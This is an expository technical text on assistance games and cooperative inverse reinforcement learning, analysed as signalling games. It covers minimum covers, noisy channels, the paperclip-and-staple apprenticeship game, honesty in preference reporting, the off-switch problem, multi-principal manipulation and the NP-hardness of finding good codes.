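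The set of all assistant actions is always a cover, so M_H ≥ M_A is always enough, even if there are infinitely many preferences. She then has one signal for each thing the assistant can do, so she can tell it what to do. Fewer signals may be enough if some assistant actions serve several purposes. If a lunch box held soup, porridge, salad and toast equally well, the mug and the lunch box would be a cover and she would need only two buttons.

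The recipe requires the human to translate her preferences into a response. She can do this in the model because she knows θ and the reward function, but that is a strong assumption about someone who asks for help because she doesn't know what would be best.

If the minimum cover is too large, the players have to choose which M_H responses to keep. The best they can earn is the largest value of

Σ_θ P(θ) · max_{a ∈ B} u(a; θ)

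over all sets B of at most M_H assistant actions. With only two buttons and no lunch box, they would keep the mug and the bowl, and the robot would be right seven times in eight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that with equally likely preferences and rewards of 0 or 1, this is the *maximum coverage* problem of computer science: given a collection of sets, pick a fixed number of them that together contain as many elements as possible. Here each assistant action stands for the set of preferences it satisfies. (Finding the best choice is hard in large games, as a later section explains.)

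### Signalling games

Philosophers and biologists have studied the game with free signals for decades. David Lewis introduced it in 1969 to explain how words could acquire meaning by convention. A sender observes the state of the world and produces a sign, and a receiver sees only the sign and acts. Both do well if the act suits the state. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes the sender's rule as a mapping from states to signs and the receiver's rule as a mapping from signs to acts, which combine into one mapping from states to acts. Human and assistant policies combine in the same way, with θ as the state. In the usual version of the game, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains, the receiver has to learn what the signs mean from the rewards. The bounds here assume that both players already know the code.

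Early models of how such codes evolve gave every state its own correct response and treated all other responses as equally useless. Counting preferences is then the right thing to do, since every preference needs a response of its own. Donaldson, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2007), in *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world*, dropped this assumption and looked at what happens when there are fewer signals than states. In one of their examples, three equally likely states have these payoffs:

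| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Each state has a different best response, so the minimum cover has three members. With three signals, the average payoff would be 23/3, or about 7.67. With two, the best code uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver answers it with response 1. The average payoff is then 7, so having one fewer signal reduces it by less than a tenth.

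The players can also get stuck with a worse code. If states 2 and 3 share a signal, the receiver's best answer to it is response 2, and the average payoff is 6. Neither player can raise this payoff alone, whether the sender regroups the states or the receiver answers differently. They would have to change together, which is why the bounds in this section assume an agreed code.

In a second example, the three best responses earn 8, 7 and 6 in their own states and at most 1 elsewhere, and a fourth response earns 3 in every state. The fourth is not in the minimum cover because it is never best. But if the states are equally likely, a receiver with no signal should choose it, because it averages 3 and each of the others averages 2.67. With two signals, the players should stop using it and can average 5, which rises to 7 with three signals. The minimum cover shows when full value is achievable,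 but when it isn't, an assistant may do best with an action that is not the best one in any state.

Donaldson and colleagues conclude that codes with few signals tend to group states by the response they require, not by how they look. They cite the southern lapwing, a bird that gives an alarm call for several species of hawk but ignores a similar-looking species that eats only fish. Vervet monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, which each require a different escape. The usual response to an eagle, looking up and running for cover, is dangerous when the attacker is a leopard. Ground squirrels' calls mostly convey how urgent the danger is, which may be all the other squirrels need to know.

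### When her actions also do some of the work

Turning on a kettle can signal a preference, but it also boils water. When the human's actions affect the reward, the players have to consider pairs of actions, one from each player. The best possible outcome under θ is the highest value of r(a_H, a_A; θ) over all pairs, and a pair that reaches it is *jointly optimal* for θ.

An assistant policy attaches one response to each human action, so it amounts to a list of M_H pairs (a_H, π_A(a_H)). Once the policy is fixed, the human can only choose from this list. If she chooses well, the players earn

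V_θ(π_A) = max over a_H of r(a_H, π_A(a_H); θ),

which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call the value of assistance. The players can therefore earn the maximum under every preference exactly when some assistant policy has, for every θ, a jointly optimal pair on its list. If there is such a policy, she picks the pair that suits her. If there is none, then whatever the assistant's policy, some θ has no jointly optimal pair on the list, and nothing she does under that θ can earn the maximum.

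This also simplifies the search, which only has to cover the assistant's policies and the human's response to each. Eight wishes, three buttons and three vessels give 177,147 pairs of human and assistant policies, but only 27 assistant policies.

The first kitchen game passes the test because the policy "mug after kettle, bowl after saucepan" includes a jointly optimal pair for both teas and one for soup. The version in which the robot pours milk or slices a lemon fails. Tea with milk needs the pair (kettle, milk) and tea with lemon needs (kettle, lemon), but a policy can include only one response to the kettle. M_H ≥ M_A therefore no longer guarantees success, even though two free buttons would have been enough here. The human could put a saucepan on the stove to mean lemon, but she would lose the half point for the right appliance. The next section covers whether that sacrifice is worthwhile.

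In other games the condition is easier to meet than the earlier one. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, goal A requires both blocks at the side, and goal B requires one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot always puts its block at the side, whatever the human does. Its list contains (side, side), which is jointly optimal for A, and (top, side), which is jointly optimal for B. The human knows what the robot will do, so she places her own block to complete the right shape. The pair always succeed even though the robot never uses what her action reveals about her goal, and a robot that did use it would do no better in this game.

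### Several rounds

If θ stays the same, the human can spread her message over several rounds. Once the players have settled on deterministic policies, θ determines her whole sequence of actions, because the assistant's replies depend only on what she has already done. In T rounds she has at most M_H^T different sequences. To give every preference its own sequence, she needs M_H^T ≥ N, or

T ≥ log N / log M_H.

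Distinguishing 1,000 preferences with four actions takes five rounds, because four rounds allow only 4⁴ = 256 sequences and five allow 4⁵ = 1,024. With three buttons, two presses would be enough to identify any of the eight wishes. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has more than 10^400 possible houses, identifying the house would take only about 1,330 yes-or-no signals. If the assistant only has to choose the right response at the end, the size of the minimum cover replaces N.

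Extra rounds let a woman signal more preferences only if she can vary her presses between rounds. If she presses the same button every time for a given wish, she has only M_H possible sequences, one per button, however many rounds there are. The assistant then cannot distinguish two wishes that share a button, just as it cannot distinguish the kitchen-lover from the study-lover. If the two wishes require different responses, the assistant will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, by a bound that *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves for passive records of behaviour. With a code that spans several rounds, her second press can give the assistant information about her wish that her first did not.

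An assistant that has to act before the message is complete does worse on average than one that knew θ from the start. Suppose it must name one of the 1,000 preferences after each of the human's actions and earns a point each time it is right. After t actions it can have at most 4^t different answers, so its chance of being right is at most 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6% in the first four rounds, and can reach 100% from the fifth. A single code achieves all of these limits. With that code, the players lose an average of 3.66 points over the first four rounds compared with a fully informed assistant, and nothing after that. This is 18% of the total over twenty rounds. If the game never ends and the discount factor is 0.9, they earn about 68% of what they would with a fully informed assistant.

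These figures assume that the assistant learns about θ only from her actions. If it also sees its score, as in the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, it learns a little more, because a score of zero rules out the preference it has just named.

If nature draws a new θ independently in every round, the human's earlier actions give the assistant no information about her current preferences. The assistant's belief returns to the prior before each new action, so its probability of naming θ correctly is at most M_H/N in every round.

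The code itself can still persist across rounds. In one of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' constructions, the human uses a string of actions to announce which policy the assistant should follow from then on. There are M_A^(M_H) assistant policies, so by the same counting argument the string needs about M_H · log M_A / log M_H actions. With four human actions and sixteen assistant actions, that is eight rounds. The human makes this announcement only once, and the assistant can then interpret her actions correctly in every later round, whatever she wants.

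### Slips

So far we have assumed that she never presses the wrong button. Suppose she now has two buttons and presses the wrong one 10% of the time, independently on each press. Information theory treats this as a noisy channel and measures the information that gets through in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

The lamp the robot sees carries at most one bit. Part of this is noise, because even someone who knew which button she meant to press would be unsure which one she hit. The remaining uncertainty is

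−0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the channel's *capacity*, the most that one press can convey on average. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely preferences takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. She therefore needs at least 9.97/0.53, or about 19, presses to name her preference almost without error, compared with ten if she never slipped.

Fano's inequality shows what happens if she stops earlier. If I is the number of bits the robot has received about θ and all N preferences are equally likely, the probability of error satisfies

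P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N.

After ten presses, I is at most 5.3, so the robot will be wrong at least 37% of the time, whatever the code. With a simple code that numbers the preferences in binary and uses one press for each digit, the robot is wrong 65% of the time, because all ten presses have to be right.

In practice she needs more than the minimum of nineteen presses, because codes approach the capacity only when messages are long, and this one is short. With 1,000 preferences, a 19-press code must fail at least 23% of the time, even if she notices each slip and adjusts the rest of her message. This bound comes from counting how many patterns of slips the code can correct. If she repeats each of the ten digits and the robot takes the majority, the message gets through about 75% of the time with three presses per digit (30 in total) and about 92% with five (50 in total). Both players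 also have to stick to the code they agreed on. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) studies when they have reason to, because neither the sender nor the receiver can make the message more reliable by being the only one to depart from the code.

Wenjun Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the same inequality to the feedback with which companies train language models. In this model, a person's values first become a judgement in her head, and the judgement then becomes an observable signal such as a rating. Each stage loses information, so the narrower stage limits the whole. The bound takes M possible targets, each with its own good response. That response costs at most ε for its own target and at least ε + Δ for any other. If the targets are equally likely and C is the capacity, the average loss is at least

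(ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M),

or zero if this is negative. The condition on the targets is important. It says that no response is good for two of them, so every good set of responses needs M members and there is no smaller cover to exploit. For an assistant that can serve many preferences with one response, M is the number of targets that truly need different treatment, which may be far below the number of preferences.

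Cao concludes that more labels cannot get a learner past this limit. This follows in Cao's setup because every sample has its own target and the learner answers each target from that target's own feedback, as in the game where nature redraws θ every round. When many signals concern the same θ, their information adds up, and the capacity in the bound is T times as large after T presses.

### Rankings and whole policies

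The human often signals her preferences by comparing options. Five dishes can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Six yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 64 of them, so the robot needs at least seven to learn the full ranking. Seven are enough, even if she only compares two dishes at a time. Ten dishes have more than 3.6 million rankings and require at least 22 answers.

If the robot will only serve her favourite dish, it has five possible responses, and three answers are enough if she can say which group of dishes the favourite is in. If she can only compare dishes in pairs, she needs four answers, because each of the other dishes must lose at least once. If one dish may be sold out, the robot must know her first and second choices. There are 20 possible ordered pairs, so it needs at least five answers.

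An incomplete ranking may also be nearly good enough. After three answers, the robot can name the right order at most 8 times in 120. But five dishes form ten pairs, and a guess that swaps two neighbouring dishes still gets nine of the ten right. The loss that Cao uses for rankings is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is only 0.1 for this guess.

As with the menu of drinks, error-free comparisons reveal only a ranking of the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model the assistance game as a signalling game in which the human's message is a set of such choices. They show a robot estimating a hidden utility curve from 8 comparisons and then from 30. The second estimate gives the same preferences as the true curve but has a slightly different shape. The robot cannot correct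 the shape, because any increasing transformation of the utilities fits the human's choices equally well.

The same counting applies to a human who signals with all her actions. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so an observer who sees her whole policy can distinguish at most that many preferences, even if she chose the policy only to signal her preference. The woman with two rooms has four policies, which can convey two bits. On a grid of 16 squares with four moves in each, she has about 4.3 billion policies, or 32 bits. That is ample for identifying one preference from a list of candidates, but not for distinguishing all possible reward functions, which form a continuum.

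### Preferences on a continuum

Even if the woman's preferences form a continuum, one action per response is enough when the assistant has only a few possible responses, because she can name the response she wants. This fails when the responses are continuous too. Suppose her ideal room temperature is equally likely to be anything between 16 and 24 °C, and the robot can set the thermostat to any value. Every ideal temperature has a different best setting, so the minimum cover is infinite and no finite set of buttons achieves full value.

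Engineers call this problem *quantization*, representing a continuous quantity with a limited number of symbols. If the loss is the square of the error and she has four buttons, the best code divides the range into four intervals of two degrees, and the robot sets the thermostat to the middle of the interval, at 17, 19, 21 or 23 °C. The error is never more than one degree, and the root-mean-square error is about 0.58. If she presses twice, the code has 16 intervals and the root-mean-square error falls to 0.14, and each further press divides it by four again.

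With several dimensions, such as temperature and brightness, the intervals become regions. If the loss grows with distance, she does best to signal whichever of the robot's settings is closest to her ideal, which divides the space into Voronoi cells. Jäger and colleagues studied such codes in 2011 as "Voronoi languages," according to *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023). *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Reasoning Meets Signaling Game for Emergent Semantic Communications* (2022) also finds Voronoi cells for artificial speakers and listeners with fewer signals than states.

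If she can't feel a difference of one degree or less, full value is possible again. The temperatures 17, 19, 21 and 23 °C then form a cover, so she needs only four buttons.

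## When a cooperative human should give up reward to signal

A cooperative human should give up reward to send a signal if it improves the assistant's response by more than she gives up. When a kitchen robot's job is to pour milk or slice a lemon, a woman who wants lemon could signal this by putting a saucepan on the stove. Soup needs neither milk nor lemon, so the robot loses nothing by always slicing a lemon after seeing the saucepan. She loses half a point for using the wrong appliance and gains half a point when the robot does the right thing, so she breaks even. If the right appliance were worth 0.4 points and the robot's help 0.6, she should send the signal.

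### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a game about office supplies. The human makes two items, and the assistant, having seen them, makes many more. If we write paperclips first and staples second, her options are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the assistant's are (0, 90), (50, 50) and (90, 0). A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth

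θp + (1 − θ)q.

Nature draws θ uniformly from [0, 1]. The researchers call this an *apprenticeship* game. The human can demonstrate what she wants in a learning phase, and the assistant then acts alone in a deployment phase.

The assistant's problem is easier because its best choice depends only on m, the mean of its belief about θ. The value of a batch is linear in θ, so its expected value is mp + (1 − m)q. An assistant that is sure θ is 0.5 should make 50 of each, and so should one that thinks θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, even though the second assistant knows its batch is not the one she would choose. Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper extends this to deployment phases with many steps, where the assistant should act as if the mean reward were the true one. This assumes that the assistant learns nothing more about her preferences once deployment starts. If it could still ask or watch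 her, it might do better to learn more before acting.

If the mean is m, the three batches are worth 90(1 − m), 50 and 90m. The assistant should make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Without a demonstration, m would be 0.5, so the assistant's batch would be worth 50.

Suppose the human gives a *demonstration by expert*, making whichever two items she values most and ignoring what the assistant will infer. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each item is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is never strictly best, and it ties with the other options only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero. Although she has three actions, the assistant can learn only whether θ is below or above 0.5.

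If the human makes two staples, the assistant knows that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so the assistant makes 90 more staples. The players then have 92 staples worth 0.75 each on average, for an expected total of 69. By symmetry, the expected total is also 69 if the human makes two paperclips.

### A loss of 0.02 for a gain of 4.1

This average hides poor results in the middle of the range. If θ is 0.49, the expert makes two staples worth 1.02, and the assistant adds 90 staples worth 45.9. She would have preferred 50 of each, which are worth 50 for any θ.

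She can get them by making one of each herself. An assistant that expects an expert will take the mixed pair to mean that θ is 0.5 and respond with 50 of each. She gives up 0.02, because her own two items are worth 1 instead of 1.02, but the assistant's batch is worth 4.1 more.

In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell derives her best policy by listing what she can end up with: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. She should switch from staples to the mixture when

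92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and from the mixture to paperclips when 92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. At these thresholds, the mixed pair costs her about 0.11 and improves the assistant's batch by the same amount.

The assistant has no reason to change its responses when she adopts this policy. The mean of its belief is now about 0.22 after two staples and 0.5 after the mixed pair, so the same three batches are still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. They are also the best pair, because none of the other 26 rules the assistant could follow earns as much, even if she adapts to it perfectly.

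The expected total is

2 ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 · (10/92) ≈ 69.272.

If the assistant knew θ, she could always make her two favourite items, worth 1.5 on average. The assistant would make the mixed batch only when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and its work would be worth

2 ∫₀^(4/9) 90(1 − θ) dθ + 50 · (1/9) ≈ 67.778.

The total is then 69.278, only 0.006 more than the players earn with three signals. Nearly all of this difference is the value she gives up by making mixed pairs. The rest comes from two narrow ranges of θ where she declines to signal. If θ is 0.445, for example, the mixed batch would be better by 0.05, but she would give up 0.11 by making the mixed pair.

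### More information, less reward

Three actions cannot identify a θ that can take any value between 0 and 1. Even with the equilibrium policy, the assistant's estimate of θ has a root-mean-square error of about 0.12. This error reduces the reward very little because the assistant has only three useful responses, and the human has an action for each. In the terms of the previous section, the minimum cover has three members.

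A human who tried to tell the assistant as much as possible about θ would do worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a policy that divides the range into thirds to illustrate how the assistant updates its belief. Each action is then equally likely, which makes the signal as informative as three actions allow. We can compare it with the other policies:

| Human policy | Makes (1, 1) when θ is | Information about θ | Expected total |
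|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by expert | exactly 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 69.000 |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1.58 bits | 68.111 |
| Equilibrium | 0.446 to 0.554 | 1.39 bits | 69.272 |

The equal-thirds policy does worse than the expert who ignores the assistant. If θ is 0.4, it produces 51 of each item, worth 51, when the human could have had 92 staples, worth 55.2. The additional information separates values of θ for which the same batch is best and groups together values for which different batches are best.

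The missing information about θ starts to matter when the assistant has more responses available. Suppose it can make any p paperclips and q staples with p² + q² = 90², so that each small change in θ calls for a slightly different mixture. An assistant that knew θ would achieve an expected total of about 74.55. Expert demonstration yields 72.65, and three signals with the best thresholds, now near 0.36 and 0.64, yield 73.68. The third signal therefore recovers only a little over half of what expert demonstration loses, compared with 98% in the original game. As with the thermostat, no finite number of human actions would recover the whole loss.

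How much reward she should give up also depends on how much the assistant can make. If it could make only 9 of one kind or 5 of each, she should make the mixed pair when θ is between 0.455 and 0.545. If the items were divisible and it could make only 0.9 of one kind or 0.5 of each, the range would shrink to between 0.483 and 0.517. The range never disappears, because a human with θ close to 0.5 hardly cares which two items she makes and so gives up almost no reward by signalling.

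A longer demonstration has too many possible versions to compare one by one. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest an approximation. Let φ(τ) be the total amount of each feature along a demonstration τ, and φ_θ the totals that the assistant would expect from someone with preferences θ. The human picks the τ that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

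The first term is her immediate reward, the second penalizes demonstrations that would mislead the assistant, and η sets how much reward she will trade for clarity. (A later section describes how this rule performed in a simulated navigation task.)

### What this means for inverse reinforcement learning

Theorem 3 of the CIRL paper draws the general conclusion. Write π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. In some apprenticeship games,

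br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

An assistant's best response to an expert is to infer her reward by IRL and then maximize the mean of the inferred reward. The theorem shows that the human's best response to such an assistant may be to stop behaving like an expert, so IRL can give its user a reason to violate the assumption it relies on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to do this and warn designers to plan for it.

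The theorem is only that such games exist. In the first kitchen game, where the robot fetched a mug or a bowl, the woman already did as well as possible by using the right appliance for what she wanted.

An IRL assistant can still respond well to a human who departs from its assumption. The office-supply assistant wrongly concludes from the mixed pair that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes the right batch, partly because of a convention about ties. If an expert with θ = 0.5 always made two staples, she would never make the mixed pair, and Bayes' rule would give no answer for an assistant that saw one. An assistant that expected a Boltzmann-rational human would not depend on this convention. It would consider the mixed pair equally likely under θ and 1 − θ, so its mean estimate of θ would be 0.5.

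In the block-building game, by contrast, the human could not have solved the problem by changing only her own policy if the assistant thought her goal was unlikely.

### Whether it pays to lie

If the assistant expects the woman with θ = 0.49 to be an expert, her action leads it to believe something false. If the two have agreed on the equilibrium code, the assistant infers from the same action only that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which is true.

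In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a human who sends an assistant a message about her preferences before it acts. In their longer treatment of the problem, they ask whether she could gain by lying. For each of n pairs of options, she can name either one as her preference or say she can't tell them apart, so there are 3ⁿ possible messages. The assistant can then carry out a new plan x, keep the status quo o, or let her decide.

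According to their Proposition 4, the honest message is always the human's best action. The robot is trying to maximize her payoff, so misleading it would only make it pursue something else. This removes the usual motive for deception, which is that the other player wants a different outcome. The proposition does not show that a literally true message is best when the human can say very little.

We can see this by changing the office-supply example so that the demonstration itself doesn't affect reward. The assistant asks the human which of the three pairs she likes best, takes her answer at face value and makes its batch accordingly. If θ is 0.49, her honest answer is two staples, which gets her a batch worth 45.9, but naming the mixed pair gets her one worth 50. Both players gain from the lie because three possible answers are too few to express what she wants.

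Benavoli and colleagues' robot can protect the human from this problem by deferring to her, which is always optimal for it if she is rational and it is uncertain about her utilities. She can then pick the better of x and o herself, whatever the robot has inferred about them. The office-supply assistant cannot defer to the human.

The researchers acknowledge that honesty may not be best if her choices are noisy. She might prefer x but know that a passing error will make her choose o, and her best message could then be one that makes the robot rate o above x. The researchers expect honesty to be best again when the players interact repeatedly and she cares about her average payoff over many errors, but they leave the proof to future work.

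### When messages cost something

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a version of their game in which each message the human sends carries a penalty proportional to its length. She sends her first message before the robot acts, so the penalty for it is the same whatever the robot does. Only deferring to her adds a further penalty, because she must then reply with a decision.

Call the cost of her reply c. If she is rational, the robot should defer when

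E[max(u(x), u(o))] − max(E[u(x)], E[u(o)]) ≥ c.

The left-hand side is how much her decision adds, on average, to the value of the best choice the robot could make alone. Suppose keeping the status quo is worth 0 and the new plan is worth either 1 or −1. If the robot considers both values equally likely, it can expect 0 by acting alone and 0.5 by deferring, so it should ask her if her reply lowers the total value by no more than 0.5. If it is 90% sure the plan is good, it can expect 0.8 by acting alone and 0.9 by deferring, so it should ask only if her reply lowers the value by no more than 0.1. If it is certain, it expects her decision to add nothing, so it should act alone if her reply would lower the value at all.

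Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values her supervisory role should not penalize the robot for communicating with her. A penalty meant to save her time also removes the robot's reason to consult her, starting with the cases in which it is most confident. This is risky if its confidence is misplaced, because the robot computes the value of asking from its own belief.

The same kind of calculation shows how much the office worker would gain by fully explaining her preferences. Also telling the assistant θ would raise the expected total by 0.278 if she demonstrates as an expert, but by only 0.006 if she uses the equilibrium code. If she uses the code, she should explain her preferences only if doing so takes almost no effort.

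### Several people, one assistant

The case for honesty depends on the assistant and the human having the same goal, which they generally don't when the assistant serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), each human tries to maximize her own payoff while the robot maximizes a combination of all the humans' payoffs, such as their sum, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

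Suppose two office workers share the assistant and tell it their values of θ, which are 0.8 for him and 0.4 for her. If both are honest, the assistant makes 90 paperclips, worth 72 to him and 36 to her, or 108 in total. If she claims her θ is 0, the assistant makes 90 staples instead. She gets 54, but he gets only 18, and the total falls to 72. He can protect himself by claiming his θ is 1, in which case the assistant makes 50 of each and both get 50. If only one of them then goes back to being honest, that person loses points, although their total would be 8 points higher if both did.

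A different rule for combining their claims won't remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues call a rule *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. They apply a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care little enough about the demonstration compared with what the robot does afterwards, the only straightforward deterministic rules either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Gibbard's 1978 theorem extends this to rules that use chance. Under its conditions, a straightforward rule must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose.

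IRL is also open to manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues studied a robot that infers a single reward from everyone's pooled demonstrations, and computed one person's best response to another on a small grid. Her best demonstration was the one she would have given anyway when the other person's preferences overlapped with hers, but she did better by distorting it when the other person cared only about a feature that was worthless to her. Under their method, she aims for features that will bring the pooled average to where she wants it, so she overshoots to offset the other person's influence.

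When several people share a robot, having to give up reward to demonstrate a preference helps keep them honest. Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people take turns operating the robot. Each person picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives her own reward for it. The robot sees which arm she picks but not her reward. After each person has had T turns, the robot picks an arm once for everybody.

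Someone who picks a worse arm to influence the robot loses at least Δ each time, where Δ is the gap between her best arm and the next best. The most she can gain from the robot's single choice is the value R* of her best arm. If she picks a best arm in less than a fraction γ of her turns, her losses therefore exceed any possible gain when

T > R* / ((1 − γ)Δ).

With R* = 0.6 and Δ = 0.2, she is worse off if she has more than 30 turns and misleads the robot in over 10% of them, whatever the others do. Fewer turns are needed if the robot counts each person's most frequent arm as one vote and picks the winner, because she then has to pick the wrong arm in about half her turns to change her vote. If everyone's best arm is worth less than 0.6 and beats the next by more than 0.2, honesty is a dominant strategy with more than six turns.

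Demonstrating offers less protection against manipulation when there are only a few turns. Fickinger and colleagues compared voting by demonstration with voting by announcement for three people and three options, when the robot acts for as long as the people do. Demonstrating prevented manipulation in one ninth of all possible combinations of preferences and never introduced it where announcing was safe.

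Even honest demonstrations may not tell the robot enough to serve a group. Suppose three arms are worth 0.51, 0.49 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.49 and 0.51 to another. If each always picks her favourite, the robot never sees anyone choose the middle arm, although it is worth 0.98 to the two combined and either favourite is worth only 0.51. The robot can help one person if it knows her favourite arm, but to help two people it has to know how they value the alternatives. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that refuses to carry out a choice the same person has made before, so each person has to move down her list and show how she ranks the arms.

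## How hard it is to find and learn a good signalling code

In the office-supply game, we could find the best code by comparing all 27 rules that the assistant might follow, but with ten human actions and ten assistant actions there would be ten billion. If the human and the assistant haven't agreed on a code in advance, they also have to end up with the same one without anyone picking it for them.

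### Planning for both players at once

Computer scientists call a cooperative problem a decentralized POMDP if each player may see things that the other does not. Such problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. A planner has to keep track of everything each player may have seen, so the hidden state includes both players' histories.

A CIRL game is easier because the human's preferences, θ, are the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an imaginary coordinator of both players needs only |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and preferences. For a woman with two rooms and eight possible wishes, there are 16 hidden states.

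The coordinator still has too many actions to choose from. It doesn't know θ, so it can't simply tell the human to switch on the kettle. It has to give her a rule that specifies an action for every θ, and it also has to choose the assistant's action. At each step it therefore has

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_A|

options. With three buttons, eight wishes and three vessels there are 3⁸ · 3 = 19,683, and each further wish triples the number.

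Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip almost all of these rules. Their method changes the Bellman update, the step in which a planning algorithm computes the value of a plan from the values of the plans that could follow it. An assistant plan σ consists of an action a_A to take now and, for each action a_H the human might take, a plan v(a_H) to follow next. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates σ it already knows what each follow-up plan is worth in every state s, which here includes θ. The human knows s too. The algorithm can therefore work out what each of her actions would be worth to her and assume that she takes the best one:

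α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · α_v(a_H)(s′).

Here α_σ(s) is the value of plan σ in state s. The algorithm finds the maximum separately for each θ. With three buttons and eight wishes, it compares 24 numbers in each world state instead of trying all 6,561 rules for the human. The rules it skips are never better than the one it keeps, so the policies are still optimal. This reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|.

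The researchers tested the update on a cooking game. In each round, the human and the robot can each add one ingredient or nothing, and they earn a point if they make the recipe the human has in mind. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, which gives the number of options in the second column:

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Time, standard update | Time, modified update |
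|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

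Malik and colleagues also built the update into two approximate planners for larger games. One, PBVI, computes values only for a sample of the beliefs the robot might hold. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version had found a plan worth 0, while the modified version had reached the maximum of 0.9025, as it also did with six and seven ingredients. The other planner, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many random games. With four ingredients and four recipes, the modified version averaged 0.63 and the standard version 0.43, but this is weaker evidence because both figures had a spread of about 0.2. In a game about a Mars rover collecting rocks, standard POMCP ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified version solved the game with two steps per turn in under two hours.

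The update also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the planner knows how likely each mistake is. In that case, the update averages over her possible actions instead of taking the maximum.

Even with this saving, CIRL games can be hard to solve. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which makes a fast method for all of them very unlikely. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the number of plans the assistant could follow. Each plan needs a follow-up for every human action, so K follow-up plans can be combined into M_A · K^(M_H) plans that start one round earlier. Adding an ingredient raises the exponent, which may be why extra ingredients slowed the planners so much.

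### One response for each action

In the one-round game, the players only have to choose how the assistant will respond to each human action, because the human can then pick the action-response pair that is best for her θ.

Suppose the woman has two buttons and six equally likely wishes, and the robot can bring one of three trays. Tray A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, tray B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and tray C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. A *greedy* method starts with the tray that satisfies the most wishes, which is A. It then adds the tray that satisfies the most remaining wishes, but B and C each add only one, so its code satisfies five wishes. The best code uses B and C and satisfies all six. The greedy method misses it because A, the best single tray, isn't part of the best pair.

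With six wishes we can check every combination, but no known method finds the best code quickly in every large game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how hard the search is by turning any maximum coverage problem, in which we may pick k sets from a collection, into an assistance game with k free signals. Each set becomes an assistant action, and each element becomes a preference.

Any choice of k sets then gives a code with one signal for each set, and any code gives a choice of at most k sets, the ones the assistant uses. The best code and the best choice of sets therefore have the same value, and a fast method for finding one would also find the other.

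Finding a code that is always worth more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best one is NP-hard, even when every reward is 0 or 1 and the signals are free. This means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems, which no one has found in decades of trying. The proof rests on a 1998 result by Uriel Feige. He showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover every element from collections in which no k sets cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e + δ of them, where e ≈ 2.718 and δ is any small positive number. An algorithm that always found such a code could distinguish the two, because it would exceed that fraction on the first kind of collection and could not on the second.

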